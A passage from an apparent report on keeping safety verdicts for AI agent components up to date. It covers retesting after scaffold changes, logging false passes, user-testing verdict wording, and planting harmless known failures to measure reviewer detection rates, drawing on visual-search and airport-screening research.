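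The firm should record both what readers understand and what they decide. A reader may understand that 1 in 40 passed components is unsafe and still skip the review because it takes a week. The firm should then speed up the review instead of rewriting the verdict. Another reader may order a review for the wrong reason, such as an alarming label that makes every component look dangerous. If the firm recorded only the decisions, it could not tell this reader from one who understood the risk.

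Questions about trust cannot replace either measure. Trust explained only 24% of the variation in how much money people handed over in Tausch and colleagues' robo-advisor experiment. The explicit banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested made people say they were less likely to return to the chatbot, but had no measurable effect on its influence. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on warnings about health chatbots, measures how confident participants say they are in judging when to rely on a chatbot. Their answers are useful, but confident participants can still judge wrongly.

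Few firms can recruit 500 procurement officers for a test. Online volunteers can reveal confusing wording, but they have little at stake. A marketplace can do better by randomly varying the wording on its real install pages and counting how many users open the full report, choose a sandbox or cancel. It should test only wording it believes to be accurate. Boards are too few for a statistical test, but a firm could ask five or six directors to read the verdict and say what they would do next. Their answers can reveal misreadings worth fixing, such as taking "below the threshold" to mean "harmless".

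### Keeping a verdict up to date

A good format does not help if the result it reports is out of date. Kassis and colleagues checked one scan of their skill library by hand. By the next scan they published, the library had grown from 154 skills to 163, and the number of findings had risen from 817 to 988. They state that their conclusion about the first scan does not apply to the second, and they ask readers to check a finding against the skill before acting on it.

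When a verdict expires, the software should change it from "pass" to "unknown" and block new installations until someone repeats the test. Copies already in use should be queued for retesting, starting with those that can reach the most sensitive data.

Some changes should trigger an immediate retest even if the model stays the same, such as a change to the scaffold, the software that organises the model's work. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras tested six leading models directly and inside three kinds of scaffold. Two scaffolds changed the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a task into pieces and combines the results, lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in 14. Between 40% and 89% of that drop came from the scaffold disrupting the format of the test questions. A team that sees a worse score after an update should therefore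 check whether the system became less safe or the test stopped working properly.

Old records can reduce the need for retesting, but they may not show what the changed system would have done. *agent-risk* treats such cases as a range of possible outcomes. Counting them all as passes would hide the uncertainty.

Companies should also log every pass that later proves wrong, with the versions of the item and the scanner, the date, how someone discovered the fault and what it cost. The log shows which kinds of fault the scanner misses, but it cannot give the error rate because it includes only the faults people found. Suppose 10,000 components pass in a year and 2.5% of them, or 250, are unsafe. If the log has 12 entries, the company has found about one in 20 of the unsafe components, and dividing 12 by 10,000 would understate the risk as 0.12%. The company still needs to inspect a random sample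 of passed items to estimate the error rate.

Outsiders will find some of the errors. Dhar and colleagues recommend that every report link to a form for challenging its claims, name the team that must respond, and state the deadline for its response. When a challenge succeeds, the publisher should correct the verdict and tell everyone who installed the item because of it.

### Planting known failures

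Experiments on attention suggest that reviewers who almost never see an unsafe item become more likely to miss one. In visual search research, this is called the low-prevalence effect. According to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, earlier researchers tried making people wait before they answered and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, but neither solved the problem. A compulsory pause before the "approve" button may therefore achieve little.

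Planting known targets worked better. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in one ordinary display in ten. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra displays, 80% containing one target letter and 20% containing the other. Students found 78.9% of the real examples of the frequently planted letter, up from 70.5%. For the other letter, detection rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. False alarms stayed below 2%.

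The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes similar to the targets they had met most often, which may explain the result. A security team that plants only skills with suspicious downloads may train its reviewers to find only those. The team should vary the faults it plants and add new kinds as attackers invent them.

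Airports already use this method. Their X-ray machines insert images of guns, knives or bombs into pictures of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners then see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise lack, because real threats are so rare. Becker and colleagues cite research finding that airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it. But the performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot check how large the benefit is.

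Nobody has shown that planted failures work for people who review AI components. Students looking for letters had a much simpler task than reviewers reading code and instructions. In the 81-student experiment, a quarter of the displays were planted, which is far more than a busy review team would accept, and a much smaller share may have less effect. The evidence justifies a trial, but not the assumption that a few planted packages a year will keep reviewers alert.

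Planted failures show how often reviewers catch faults, which is useful even if planting them does not improve attention. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted faults, the company can estimate r in the cost formula at 75%, which raises the threshold for a worthwhile review from 1% to 1.3%. The true figure for r may be lower if real faults are harder to spot. Reviewers should learn the answer immediately after each planted item, since feedback improved performance in the letter experiments. The planted packages must be harmless, and the system must block their release even when a reviewer approves them.
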